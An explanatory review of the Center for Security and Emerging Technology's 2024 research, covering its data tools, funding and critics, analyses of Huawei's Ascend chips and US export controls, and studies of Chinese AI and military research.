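# The Center for Security and Emerging Technology in 2024: AI Safety Institutes, Open Models, Huawei Chips and Chinese Research

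## What CSET is and what it published in 2024

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a policy research organisation within Georgetown University's Walsh School of Foreign Service in Washington, DC. Its staff study how artificial intelligence (AI), advanced computing and biotechnology affect national and international security. Their reports and briefings are mainly for people in the US government, including members of Congress, their aides, and officials in federal agencies and the armed forces. Georgetown launched CSET in 2019, and in 2023 it reported having 63 full-time staff (CSET, 2023).

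CSET pays outside researchers for technical projects through its Foundational Research Grants. This is the closest it comes to the work of a laboratory such as OpenAI or Google DeepMind, since it does not build AI systems itself. In 2024 one grantee, the nonprofit OpenMined, helped Anthropic and the UK government run a testing exercise on software that lets outsiders examine a company's private model without exposing the company's intellectual property.

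CSET is harder to distinguish from a campaign group. Its *Funding Policy* states, "We do not advocate for policies," but adds that publications may include researchers' views on which actions would promote security. In practice the researchers do recommend measures, and CSET counts it as a success when governments adopt them. Its 2023 report noted with satisfaction that President Biden's executive order on outbound investment reflected some of the policies its researchers had recommended. Under CSET's own rules, its researchers do not lobby for the measures they recommend.

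Some of CSET's 2024 work contributed to debates that continue today. Analysts disagree about how well export controls work. These rules require a government licence before certain goods or technology may go to a foreign buyer, and Washington has applied them to advanced AI chips bound for China since October 2022. CSET's China specialists also studied how strong Chinese AI research is, and its governance researchers studied how governments should check advanced AI. The debate over governance includes open-weight models and AI safety institutes. Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters of an open-weight model, which are the numbers that determine how it behaves (CSET usually called these "open models" in 2024). AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced models and develop methods and guidance for doing so.

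### The year's output

CSET's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) reports over 80 pieces of analysis and dozens of translations, along with hundreds of briefings for officials and industry leaders. For 2023, CSET counted more than 50 reports and, separately, more than 50 blog posts and commentaries. The 2024 total has no such breakdown, so the figures don't reliably show a decline.

CSET named its four most widely read works of 2024 but gave no readership figures. The first explains how large language models, the systems behind chatbots, work by predicting the next word. *Building the Tech Coalition* covers Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that applies AI to military intelligence, and how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used its software. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* covers Chinese views on AI in warfare. The fourth examines Huawei's AI chips and the limits of US export controls.

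CSET researchers Ngor Luong and Jack Corrigan testified in February before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, about emerging technologies in the competition between the two countries. Helen Toner, then CSET's director of strategy, spoke to the Senate Judiciary Committee about AI governance in September. In November, CSET researcher Sam Bresnick testified before one of that committee's subcommittees about American technology companies' dependence on China. The hearing drew at length on his report *Which Ties Will Bind?*, on how such business ties might sway companies in a conflict.

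### How CSET gathers evidence

Much of CSET's work on China starts with translation. An in-house service translates foreign-language documents, most of them Chinese, into English for CSET's analysts and outside users, adding a synopsis, a description of the source and notes on terminology. CSET reported that by the end of 2023 the service had translated 510 documents and published 192 of them, including China's 14th Five-Year Plan. For large batches, the data team uses Google's machine translation, which CSET calls "rough-and-ready". A translated plan is good evidence of what a ministry or an author wanted readers to do or believe, but much weaker evidence that anyone carried it out. Open sources also leave out whatever Beijing keeps secret, and outsiders cannot check the 318 translations CSET had not published.

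Counts of research papers show roughly how much a country, company or institute publishes, and in which fields. CSET's analysts draw on the Merged Academic Corpus, a database of over 280 million scholarly articles, in which machine-learning models identify papers on AI and on subfields such as computer vision. The analysts use citations as a proxy for quality. In the company data, a "highly cited" AI paper is one in the top tenth of its year by citations. The counts miss research that a company or an army keeps to itself. They also miss the newest work, because the databases lag. CSET gives every organisation on a paper full credit, so a paper with authors at Microsoft and Pfizer adds one to each company's total, and adding the totals together counts it twice.

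Analysts use technical documentation to study hardware, including Huawei's chips. Specifications can show what a chip is designed to do, often including its operations per second, but not how many working chips a factory produces or how well software runs on them in customers' systems.

The Project Maven work is a case study. CSET also used case studies in its 2024 report on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. Interviews and records from one organisation can show how a decision came about, which a count of papers cannot. But CSET describes the 18th Airborne Corps as a success, and one success doesn't show how many other units tried the same things and failed.

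CSET holds workshops on topics where data is scarce. In 2024 it held one on AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with limited supervision, and another with operators of critical infrastructure about using AI in their plants and networks. Workshops quickly show what specialists worry about and where they disagree, but the results depend heavily on who is invited, and agreement among participants doesn't show how common a problem is. Surveys are less prone to these weaknesses. In an earlier project, CSET asked more than 400 AI researchers about the limits on progress, and they ranked people ahead of computing power. But the survey recorded what researchers believed at the time, which may not be what actually drives progress.

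### The Emerging Technology Observatory

CSET publishes much of its data through the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a free public platform launched in 2022. CSET's *Emerging Technology Observatory* describes the current tools. Scout helps English readers find Chinese writing on science and technology, and the Supply Chain Explorer shows who makes what in advanced chip production. The Country Activity Tracker compares countries' AI research, patents and investment. The Map of Science groups papers into clusters on a common problem, so users can look for fast-growing areas without guessing keywords. In *CSET*, an interview with Jordan Schneider for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Dewey Murdick, CSET's director from its early years until 2025, said an early version of the map had about 240 million articles in roughly 240,000 clusters, of which about 126,000 were active.

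ETO added two tools in 2024. One, the Private-Sector AI-Related Activity Tracker (PARAT), went live in June. CSET already had a version by February 2022, when *Exploring CSET's PARAT* (Abdulla, 2022) began a series of short analyses of its data. PARAT covered hundreds of companies, including the whole S&P 500 and the best-known developers of generative AI, and provided data on each company's AI papers, AI patents and AI workers.

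Staff at the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) chose the companies to suit CSET's research priorities and users' requests, so the list was not a representative sample of the industry. ETO's *Documentation* for the underlying dataset explains the rest of the procedure. Annotators matched each company to its identifiers in other databases, wrote search patterns to catch variant names, and credited many subsidiaries' work to the parent. ETO linked papers to companies by the authors' stated affiliations. It counted all the filings for one invention, in any country, as a single patent, and used keywords and patent-office codes to sort patents by use, such as banking or the military. The workforce figures came from LinkedIn, which China blocks. ETO urged "extreme caution" with figures for companies outside the United States, so they are a poor basis for comparing Chinese firms with American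 ones.

PARAT users could find companies with many AI patents but few AI publications by keeping only those with more than a hundred AI patents and sorting them by AI publications, lowest first. ETO closed the tool on 11 May 2026, but the data are still free to download, and the same filter works in a spreadsheet. The data were last updated in October 2025, and the workforce figures date from late 2024.

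AGORA, the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive, officially launched in December 2024 after a trial version in July. It collects laws, regulations, standards and similar documents that deal directly with AI, with full text, summaries and thematic labels. It excludes older laws of general application, even where they plainly affect AI. For example, it leaves out the Civil Rights Act of 1964 but would include a federal rule applying that act to discriminatory AI. A count of AGORA entries therefore measures responses to modern AI and omits much of the law that applies to it.

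Screeners search official registers and other trackers, decide whether a document qualifies, and usually divide it into segments. They also break up omnibus laws, such as the annual US defence authorisation act, so that each AI provision gets its own entry. A commercial language model then drafts the summaries. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* for AGORA, a human annotator revises them and decides which of 77 labels apply, and a second annotator reviews the result. The labels fall under five headings: the risks a document governs, the harms it aims to prevent, its governance strategies, its incentives for compliance, and the sectors it addresses.

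*Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*, by Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, reports a test in which two separate pairs of annotators labeled the same 21 documents. Their agreement scored 0.83 on a standard measure that corrects for chance and reaches 1 when agreement is perfect. Scores for individual labels ranged from 0.43 to 1. The overall score is respectable, but a finding that rests on one of the labels with lower scores is worth checking against the documents themselves.

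A useful first search in AGORA is the collection of Chinese law and policy, filtered by the label "evaluation", which marks documents that require or encourage the testing of AI systems. The results may omit relevant documents, because ETO aims for full coverage only of US federal laws, regulations and executive orders since 2020, and collects other material as it can.

Unlike PARAT, AGORA is still growing. By June 2026 it held over 1,000 documents, 67 of them added in four months, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI innovation and security executive order, Ghana's National AI Strategy, state docs* (2026). Documents are sometimes added before they are fully reviewed. The entry for the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Ghana National AI Strategy* had no thematic labels yet and carried a notice that its summary was machine-generated and had not been reviewed by an editor.

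### Funders, critics and a change of director

CSET lives on philanthropy. It lists its donors by size of gift in the 2024 annual report:

| Size of gift | Donors |
|---|---|
| $10 million or more | Open Philanthropy |
| $1 million to $9,999,999 | Musk Foundation; NobleReach Foundation; Patrick J. McGovern Foundation; William & Flora Hewlett Foundation |
| $500,000 to $999,999 | Diller – von Furstenberg Foundation |
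| $200,000 to $499,999 | Alfred P. Sloan Foundation; Effective Giving; Frontier Model Forum AI Safety Fund; Rob Granieri Fund; Rockefeller Foundation |
| $15,000 to $199,999 | Anonymous; Chao Family; Chan Zuckerberg Initiative; Google Research; Microsoft; National Science Foundation; Schmidt Sciences |
| $2,500 to $14,999 | Domino Data Lab; Timothy McDonald |

Open Philanthropy has mattered more to CSET than its place in the top band shows. The foundation, funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, started CSET with $55 million over five years. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2019) lists that grant under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI." The foundation later gave CSET its second large grant, of $42 million. CSET's 2023 report put Open Philanthropy in a band of its own, at $100 million or more.

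Critics on the left and the right have drawn attention to this. Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) places CSET within effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good. The article says the October 2022 chip export controls "gave every indication of being carefully directed by" CSET, and points to senior White House figures with CSET ties who had earlier written in favour of using such controls to slow China's progress in AI.

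The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) cites documents showing that Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, took a White House post in 2021 and brought in Ben Buchanan, who had led CSET's cybersecurity project. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and the government reimbursed the university, as the law on such secondments allows. Buchanan later helped design the chip controls. Moskovitz was a major early investor in Anthropic, which later urged the Trump administration to keep the controls. Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff".

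CSET describes its approach as "independent of government, funder or ideological perspectives". Its written policy requires staff to disclose outside interests and provides for recusal when conflicts arise. Murdick told Schneider that a "firewall" separated funders from the work, and that they had no editorial control or say over hiring. Schneider was not wholly persuaded and replied that the dynamic is different when all the money comes from a single donor.

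The critics' evidence shows that people with CSET ties helped to make the policy, and CSET itself has claimed credit for informing several administrations' thinking on chipmaking equipment. The evidence does not show that a donor dictated a finding, and the Examiner's own reporter conceded that such ties don't prove it. By Murdick's account, the analyst Saif Khan reached his conclusion about chipmaking equipment on his own, after CSET gave him years to study the competition with China. The firewall, if it holds, protects conclusions like that from donors. It does less to limit their influence on the choice of field, because a foundation worried about advanced AI paid for a research centre to monitor it.

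CSET's donors have also changed. Murdick had told Schneider that CSET took no money from governments or corporations. By 2024 its donors included Microsoft, Google Research, the National Science Foundation, which is a US government agency, and the safety fund of the Frontier Model Forum, a body set up by leading AI developers. CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), which lists only that year's gifts, does not include Open Philanthropy. One of the two donors of $1 million or more is Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm. Nvidia, whose chips the export controls restrict, gave less than $15,000. CSET is becoming less dependent on one foundation, but part of the replacement money comes from companies with a direct stake in the subjects it studies.

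Murdick left the directorship in 2025. Helen Toner became interim executive director on 2 September, according to CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director* (2025), and her staff profile, CSET's *Helen Toner*, now lists her as Executive Director. She had helped found CSET and had earlier worked at Open Philanthropy. In October, CSET launched an advisory board whose six founding members include Alan Estevez, who as Under Secretary of Commerce had run the bureau that administers US export controls.

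## Huawei's Ascend chips and whether export controls work

Huawei designs the Ascend line of AI chips and pays other companies to make them. In 2019 it launched the Ascend 910, which the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) made on its 7-nanometre process. The "7-nanometre" label refers to a generation of manufacturing, and lower numbers mean more transistors in the same area. That year the Trump administration also barred American companies from supplying Huawei without a licence, according to *Balancing the Ledger*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. TSMC isn't American, so it could keep making Huawei's chips.

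Washington closed that route in 2020 by applying the Foreign Direct Product Rule to Huawei. The rule extends US export controls to goods made abroad with American technology. According to the think tank CNAS (2023), it can stop a company outside the United States from selling China any chips it made with American equipment. TSMC used such equipment, so it stopped making the Ascend 910, and Huawei lost its only source of the chip.

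*Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of export controls against China, quotes press claims that the sanctions were a "lethal blow" and had left Huawei "crippled". Then, in October 2022, a new Ascend 910B series appeared in technical documents. That same month, the Biden administration stopped sales to China of any AI chip as capable as Nvidia's A100 and of the equipment for making such chips. It tightened the rules a year later.

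In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading contract chipmaker. CSIS's *Contextualizing the National Security Concerns over China’s Domestically Produced High-End Chip* quotes Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo's response that there was "no evidence" China could make such chips at scale.

### The Ascend 910 and 910B compared

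In June 2024 Jacob Feldgoise and Hanna Dohmen of CSET published a comparison of the two Ascend generations, based on technical documentation for the chips and for over 20 server products that contained them. Huawei's naming complicates the comparison because the 2019 generation includes a "910 B", with a space, which is a different chip from the 910B.

Both generations consist mainly of repeated blocks called AI cores. Each core has a matrix unit, which multiplies grids of numbers and does most of the computation in training a model, and at least one vector unit, which handles simpler operations on lists of numbers. The 910 has 30 to 32 active cores with one vector unit each. The 910B has 20 to 25 active cores with two vector units each, and twice the on-chip memory.

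Feldgoise and Dohmen calculated the 910B's peak speed in TFLOPS, or trillions of operations per second, at 16-bit precision:

8,704 operations per cycle per core × active cores × clock speed in GHz ÷ 1,000

For the 910B3, with 20 cores at 1.8 GHz, the formula gives 313 TFLOPS, the speed Huawei reported. Huawei's documents listed the chip at 1.65 GHz, which would give 287 TFLOPS, so Feldgoise and Dohmen concluded that the listing was a mistake and used the clock speed of the closely related 910B2.

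The fastest 910 reaches 320 TFLOPS on paper and the fastest 910B reaches 400, compared with 312 for Nvidia's A100. Feldgoise and Dohmen attributed 40 of the extra 80 TFLOPS to a faster clock and 20 to the second vector unit. They attributed the other 20 to a change in counting, since Huawei included the vector units in the 910B's total but not in the 910's. They estimated that the 910 would have scored 340 under the newer method, making the real gain 60.

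That split doesn't fit Huawei's own description of the core. *DaVinci*, the architecture slides by Liao, Tu and colleagues (2019), lists 8,192 operations per cycle for the matrix unit and 256 for the vector unit. These numbers agree with CSET's formula, because 8,192 plus two vector units at 256 makes 8,704. But the 910 has only one vector unit per core, which adds about 3 percent, or 10 TFLOPS. CSET's figure of 340 comes from adding two. In the 910B, the two vector units supply only about 24 of the 400 TFLOPS.

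By Huawei's figures, the change in counting accounts for about 10 TFLOPS of the increase and the second vector unit for about 12. The remaining 58 come from a faster clock, minus the loss from having fewer cores. The clock had to rise by about half, from roughly 1.2 to 1.8 GHz. The correction slightly favours Huawei and makes the real gain 70 TFLOPS, but the 910B is still about 1.2 times as fast as its predecessor.

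### Why the 910B has fewer cores

Feldgoise and Dohmen offered two explanations. SMIC's process may have produced so many defects that Huawei could switch on only 20 to 25 of the 32 cores on each chip. Or Huawei may have designed a smaller die, the piece of silicon that holds the circuits, so that SMIC could cut more of them from each wafer. They gave the example of the 910's compute die, which measured 456 square millimetres, with 120 fitting on a wafer. Removing six cores would shrink the die to 422 square millimetres, allowing 131 per wafer, or 9 percent more. They cautioned that the 910B's larger memory would use up some of the space saved.

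It seems to have used up far more than that. In 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that each of the two dies in the later Ascend 910C measures about 665 square millimetres. The 910B uses the same dies, according to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a report from the chip analysis firm SemiAnalysis. So the new die was nearly 50% larger than the old one, and Huawei got fewer from each wafer. Huawei may still have left out cores to stop the die growing further. A photograph of the die could show whether the 910B also has dead cores, but specification sheets cannot, because they list only active ones.

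### The case that controls slowed Huawei

Feldgoise and Dohmen concluded that the controls had "almost certainly slowed Huawei's progress". Huawei needed at least two years to redesign its chip for a Chinese factory, and the new version was only modestly better. Over roughly the same period, Nvidia went from the A100 to the H100, which is three times as fast, at 989.5 TFLOPS. Huawei had unveiled the 910, with similar speed on paper to the A100, before the A100 came out, so its designers were not far behind Nvidia's when they lost access to TSMC. That makes it less likely that the gap opened just because Nvidia had better engineers.

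Chris McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025, made a stronger case from later data. He compared Nvidia's and Huawei's published plans and found that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's and would be seventeen times as powerful in 2027. Huawei says it will make up for weaker chips with larger numbers. McGuire calculated that even if Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025 and four million in 2027, its total computing power would fall from about 5 percent of Nvidia's to 2 percent.

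McGuire used advertised speeds, which probably overstate how well Huawei's chips perform. He cites researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, who found that the 910C performed 60 percent as well as an H100.

### Limits, costs and workarounds

A month after the Ascend study, Dohmen and Feldgoise joined Charles Kupchan, a professor of international affairs at Georgetown, to write *The Limits of the China Chip Ban* (2024) for Foreign Affairs. They accepted that the controls could hold back AI across China's economy, but argued that the benefit would be temporary and the cost high. Chinese companies that could no longer buy foreign equipment would buy Chinese equipment instead, and the revenue would pay for better tools. American and allied suppliers would lose sales that had funded their research. Kupchan and his co-authors wanted Washington to use the delay to invest in new kinds of computing,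 such as chips that process data with light.

They also doubted that the controls would have much effect on the Chinese military, the stated target. Most weapons run on older chips that the rules don't cover, and a military needs few advanced ones. Dohmen, Feldgoise and Kupchan wrote that 3,500 smuggled H100s could train a relatively advanced language model in 11 minutes. That figure is far too low for a full training run. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ operations, which would occupy 3,500 H100s for about a day even at their full rated speed. A day is still short enough to support their argument.

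Their prediction about Chinese industry has come partly true. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022. Foreign Policy In Focus' *The Chip War with China Is Failing* cites a February 2026 analysis that found China's equipment makers far more mature than anyone would have expected a few years earlier. It is harder to say how much of this the controls caused, because Beijing was already investing heavily in chips before 2022.

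China has been slower to catch up at the leading edge. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns, and none has reached China since 2019, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *In the Chip War, Export Bans Have Worked*. Epoch AI expects SMIC to remain at the equivalent of 5 nanometres or worse until at least the end of the decade. In 2024, the Foreign Affairs article predicted that China would make the necessary equipment "before long".

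Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024), in *Whack-a-Chip*, went further and called controls on hardware futile. Their main evidence was Hunyuan-Large, a language model the Chinese company Tencent released in November 2024. Tencent said it had trained the model on Nvidia's H20, a chip Nvidia designed to fall just within the US limits. Gupta and colleagues checked this claim against the published code, which used a communication library that works only with Nvidia chips, a number format that only newer Nvidia chips support, and a networking feature that Nvidia reserves for data centres. This ruled out consumer chips and older hardware, but could not distinguish an H20 from an H100.

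Tencent got more out of the H20 with software. It built the model so that only part of it runs for each input, used numbers with fewer bits to save memory, and split the work across many chips. Gupta and colleagues added that Chinese companies could stockpile restricted chips before a ban, smuggle them, or rent them from cloud providers abroad. They argued that if Washington lowered its limits on chip speed, Nvidia would design another chip just under them.

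This is good evidence that the 2023 limits were loose, but weak evidence that China could do as well if Washington also stopped sales of Nvidia's H20, because Tencent still needed that chip. Gupta and colleagues also understated the H20's handicap. They put its performance at three-quarters of an H100's, whereas McGuire's figures imply about a sixth of the processing power. That makes both Tencent's achievement and the burden of the rules look greater. Gupta and colleagues compared Tencent's model only with open-weight rivals, so the result did not show that it had matched the best closed American systems.

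### Who made the dies

Feldgoise and Dohmen had called the 910B "a true Chinese-made alternative" to the A100. Four months later, CSET's *TSMC Chips Ended Up in Devices Made by China’s Huawei* (2024) noted that The New York Times had cited their study in a report that TSMC's chips were reaching Huawei despite the controls. Patel and colleagues put the total at more than 2.9 million Ascend dies. According to Epoch AI, Huawei bought the wafers through a company called Sophgo, and a later teardown of the 910C found dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea.

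The CSET study relied on press reports when it said SMIC made the 910B, because the specifications don't name the factory. McGuire thinks TSMC may have made almost all the 910B and 910C dies, and SMIC few or none. He points out that the chips Huawei planned for 2026, when it would depend on SMIC, have less processing power than the 910C. Patel and colleagues disagree, and expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. The 910B also appears in documents from 2022, whereas McGuire dates the illicit TSMC production to 2023 and 2024, so SMIC may well have made the earliest 910Bs.

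If McGuire is right, the 910B is poor evidence of Chinese manufacturing progress, and CSET overstated that part of its case. But CSET's conclusion that the controls slowed Huawei becomes stronger, because Huawei would probably not have risked buying through an intermediary if SMIC could have met its needs. The episode also supports Gupta and colleagues' argument about evasion. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, published in March 2025, takes a middle position. It attributes DeepSeek's success partly to failures in the early controls, but argues that controls can still work if Washington prevents large-scale smuggling and keeps Huawei and SMIC from building a viable alternative.

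### How many chips Huawei makes

In June 2025 Under Secretary of Commerce Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, as Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most* reported. Other estimates are several times higher.

| Source | Year | Ascend chips | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kessler, via Wccftech | 2025 | At most 200,000 | Chips Huawei can make |
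| McGuire | 2025 | 400,000, or 800,000 in his high case | Assumed production of the 910C |
| Patel and colleagues | 2025 | 805,000 | Shipments, including TSMC dies |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 800,000 | Production, including foreign parts |
| Patel and colleagues | 2026 | 250,000–300,000 | 910Cs that Chinese-made memory can support |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million | Production with memory from all sources |

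Part of the disagreement is over what to count. A 910C contains two dies, so a count of dies can be double the count of finished chips. An estimate of what Chinese factories can produce will also be lower than an estimate of what Huawei ships from its stock of TSMC dies. Kessler's figure would be easier to reconcile with the others if he meant only chips with Chinese-made dies. Even then, Patel and colleagues think it is too low, because SMIC could make over a million dies a year with a small share of its advanced capacity.

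High-bandwidth memory (HBM) explains most of the rest. AI chips need these stacks of memory, placed beside the die, to feed it data quickly. The United States announced controls on HBM in December 2024 and required full compliance at the end of the month. According to Patel and colleagues, the South Korean company Samsung shipped seven million stacks to China between the announcement and the deadline. They predicted that Ascend output would fall in 2026 once that stockpile ran out.

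Epoch AI estimates that output nearly doubled instead. Its total of 1.5 million chips includes 750,000 that Huawei redesigned to use slower, more plentiful memory, and about 500,000 that use stockpiled or smuggled HBM. Only 240,000 use Chinese HBM, which is close to what Patel and colleagues had forecast. They were right about the shortage but had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models.

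McGuire described his high case as double the highest public estimate, but Patel and colleagues had published nearly the same number three months earlier. His comparison with Nvidia still holds because he had tested it using the high case. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 computing output at less than 4 percent of Nvidia's.

### Chips and rules in late 2026

Huawei's current chip, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions. The 950PR has slower memory and is used for reading prompts, which depends more on arithmetic than on memory. The 950DT, due in the last quarter of 2026, has HBM and suits generating answers. Both have about half the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Their dies are about 400 square millimetres each, much smaller than the 910C's. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank them because large dies fail too often at SMIC, so the explanation Feldgoise and Dohmen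 proposed for the 910B may fit the 950 better.

American policy has both tightened and loosened. In May 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" could violate US export controls, Chen reported in *Trump’s new chip policy puts spotlight on Huawei’s secretive Ascend AI chips*. The same month, BIS stopped enforcing a Biden-era rule that would have required licences for AI chips worldwide.

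On 8 December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales to China of Nvidia's H200, which has over six times the processing power of the H20. According to McGuire, officials acted partly out of concern that Huawei was becoming a serious competitor. He thought the evidence contradicted this, and calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

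In November 2026 the administration tightened the rules on renting chips. Until then a Chinese company could legally use restricted chips in a data centre abroad, one of the gaps that Gupta and colleagues had described. BIS (2026) presented its new rule as a way to stop companies using remote access to avoid the limits on shipping chips. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters have needed a licence since 19 November to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold equals about 760 H100s. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

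The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers. And it makes it harder for chip factories to treat an unapproved designer's advanced chips as exempt from the controls, which is directly relevant to how Huawei got its dies from TSMC.

### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Teardowns of Ascend chips from several production dates would show how many dies came from SMIC and how many from TSMC. SMIC's yields on its own dies would show whether it can make large chips economically. SMIC and Huawei have little reason to publish this information, but laboratories can open chips obtained from customers or smugglers.

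Huawei's output in 2027 will also help show whether the controls work. Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC dies to run out by mid-2026, and Epoch AI expects the foreign HBM to be gone by the end of that year. If production then falls to what Chinese memory makers can support, the controls were working and the stockpiles hid their effect. If production keeps rising without smuggled parts, and customers confirm the chips' speed in use, Dohmen, Feldgoise and Kupchan were right that the advantage would be short.

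Gupta and colleagues' argument is about how good a model a company can train with the hardware it has, so chip counts cannot settle it. Chinese developers would have to disclose which chips they used, how many and for how long, so that this could be compared with the performance of the resulting models. The number and location of H200s sold to China would also matter, because a Chinese model trained on them is little evidence of whether the controls failed.

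## How strong Chinese AI research is

A country short of chips may still have many good AI researchers. CSET published two views of Chinese research in 2024. One is that China has built a large, state-directed system with its own goals, which outsiders misjudge when they look only for copies of American work. The other is that China's huge output of papers hides the obstacles it faces. Sam Bresnick wrote or co-wrote reports supporting each view, so the two don't come from rival groups of researchers.

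### The Chinese Academy of Sciences

The Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS) answers directly to China's cabinet and spent 28 percent of the country's basic research money in 2023. In *Fueling China's Innovation*, McFaul, Dohmen and colleagues (2024) described how CAS headquarters appoints the leaders of 115 research institutes, divides the money among them and assesses their results. Each institute must keep to one research direction, make three major breakthroughs within five to ten years, and set five priorities every five years.

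McFaul and colleagues compared CAS with foreign institutions using the Merged Academic Corpus, a database of mostly English-language papers. They found that CAS published more papers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) from 2010 to 2022 than any other institution in the world. For work inside China, they used the China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), a database of mainly Chinese-language papers. It included 23,431 AI papers from CAS institutes between 2010 and 2021, more than twice as many as from Wuhan University, which ranked second. Eight CAS institutes produced half of these papers. The AI figures come only from CNKI, so they show that CAS leads within China but not how its AI research compares with that of American universities or companies.

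CAS also founds companies and helps make policy. The computer maker Lenovo, the speech-recognition company iFLYTEK and the AI chip designer Cambricon all began with its support. Twenty of its academicians, the senior scientists who advise the government, sit on the Communist Party's 205-member Central Committee, up from eight a decade earlier. McFaul and colleagues warned that these roles can conflict. An institute that needs revenue may neglect basic research, for instance, and CAS may resist reforms that would weaken it. They made no detailed recommendations, but urged American policymakers to understand CAS better. The Wire China's *The Long Arm of the Chinese Academy of Sciences* (2026) reports that CAS will bear much of the responsibility for the scientific goals in China's latest five-year plan.

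### Brain-computer interfaces

CSET's annual report praises an unnamed 2024 study for showing that "China's distinct approach requires analysis on its own terms". The best match is *Bibliometric Analysis of China’s Non-Therapeutic Brain-Computer Interface Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2024), which argues that China is pursuing at least three routes to human-level AI. Chinese scientists are training large models on data, as American companies do, but they are also copying the brain's circuits and trying to connect human brains directly to computers through brain-computer interfaces.

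The study tested whether published research supported China's stated ambitions for the last of these routes. A search for "brain-computer interface" in English and Chinese returned 1,562 papers with Chinese affiliations. Two specialists separately judged whether each paper could help enhance the minds of healthy people, and they agreed that 106 could. The team added 35 papers from other sources, searched co-authors and references for more, and finished with 663 papers and 114 patents.

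The specialists judged that Chinese work on devices worn outside the skull was as good as that of other advanced countries, and that work on implants was catching up. About 84 percent of the papers had no authors from foreign institutions, so the field doesn't seem to depend on direct foreign collaboration. Hannas and colleagues recommended that a monitoring programme track the field through open sources.

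Having experts read papers is a better test of quality than counting them. But the team selected papers that fitted the goal, so the collection cannot show how much of China's AI effort goes toward that goal. One of the experts, neuroscientist Max Riesenhuber, also called controlling drones with brain signals a gimmick for now because manual control works much better. This evidence falls well short of supporting the study's conclusion that the research positions China to merge human and machine intelligence.

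### Obstacles to military AI

An army may be unable to use good research. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) searched CNKI for articles from 2020 to 2022 that mentioned AI together with weapons, deterrence or strategic stability. He read 130 and focused on the 59 that discussed barriers to military AI. People affiliated with the People's Liberation Army (PLA) wrote 20 of these, defence-industry engineers and researchers wrote 16, and academics at civilian universities wrote 12. The other 11 were by people with different or unknown affiliations.

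Most of these writers thought the United States was ahead. Their most specific complaints were about data. Some military records existed only on paper, and the services found it hard to share their data. China had not fought a war in over four decades, so it had little combat data for training AI, and its exercises were a poor substitute. The writers also complained that Chinese sensors were low-quality, that communications links were too slow or too easy to jam, and that the PLA lacked common technical standards and adequate ways of testing AI weapons. Many did not trust AI because its decisions were hard to explain or predict and an enemy could deceive it with manipulated inputs. Some feared that such failures could start or escalate a war.

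Bresnick noted that the American military has similar trouble with trust, data management and network security. He thought the shortage of combat data, the weak sensors and the lack of standards and testing might be more specific to China. He recommended that the two governments discuss limits on AI in nuclear command, standards for testing military AI, and confidence-building measures.

The articles are somewhat credible because their authors wrote for other Chinese experts and took a professional risk by criticising the PLA. But many of these writers had no access to secret programmes, as Bresnick acknowledged, and some had reasons to exaggerate. The harshest account of Chinese sensors came from the vice chairman of a sensor industry alliance, who wanted the state to fund sensor companies. The other 71 articles did not discuss barriers, so the 59 are not a fair sample of Chinese military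 opinion. The 59 also date from before 2023, so they cover almost nothing the PLA has done with large language models.

Bresnick later took a more favourable view of the PLA. According to Shimabukuro (2026), whose summary was written with help from an AI tool, Bresnick and two CSET colleagues argued in March 2026 that the PLA's technology strategy was working. They had mapped more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals and nearly 3,000 contract awards from 2023 and 2024. These records are better evidence of effort than journal articles, because the PLA was committing money, but they don't show that the systems work. Bresnick's *China Bets Big on Military AI* describes the remaining obstacles as dependence on foreign chips, a possible shortage of skilled staff, and centralised decision-making that may stop officers from making good use of AI advice.

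### Scientists who return to China

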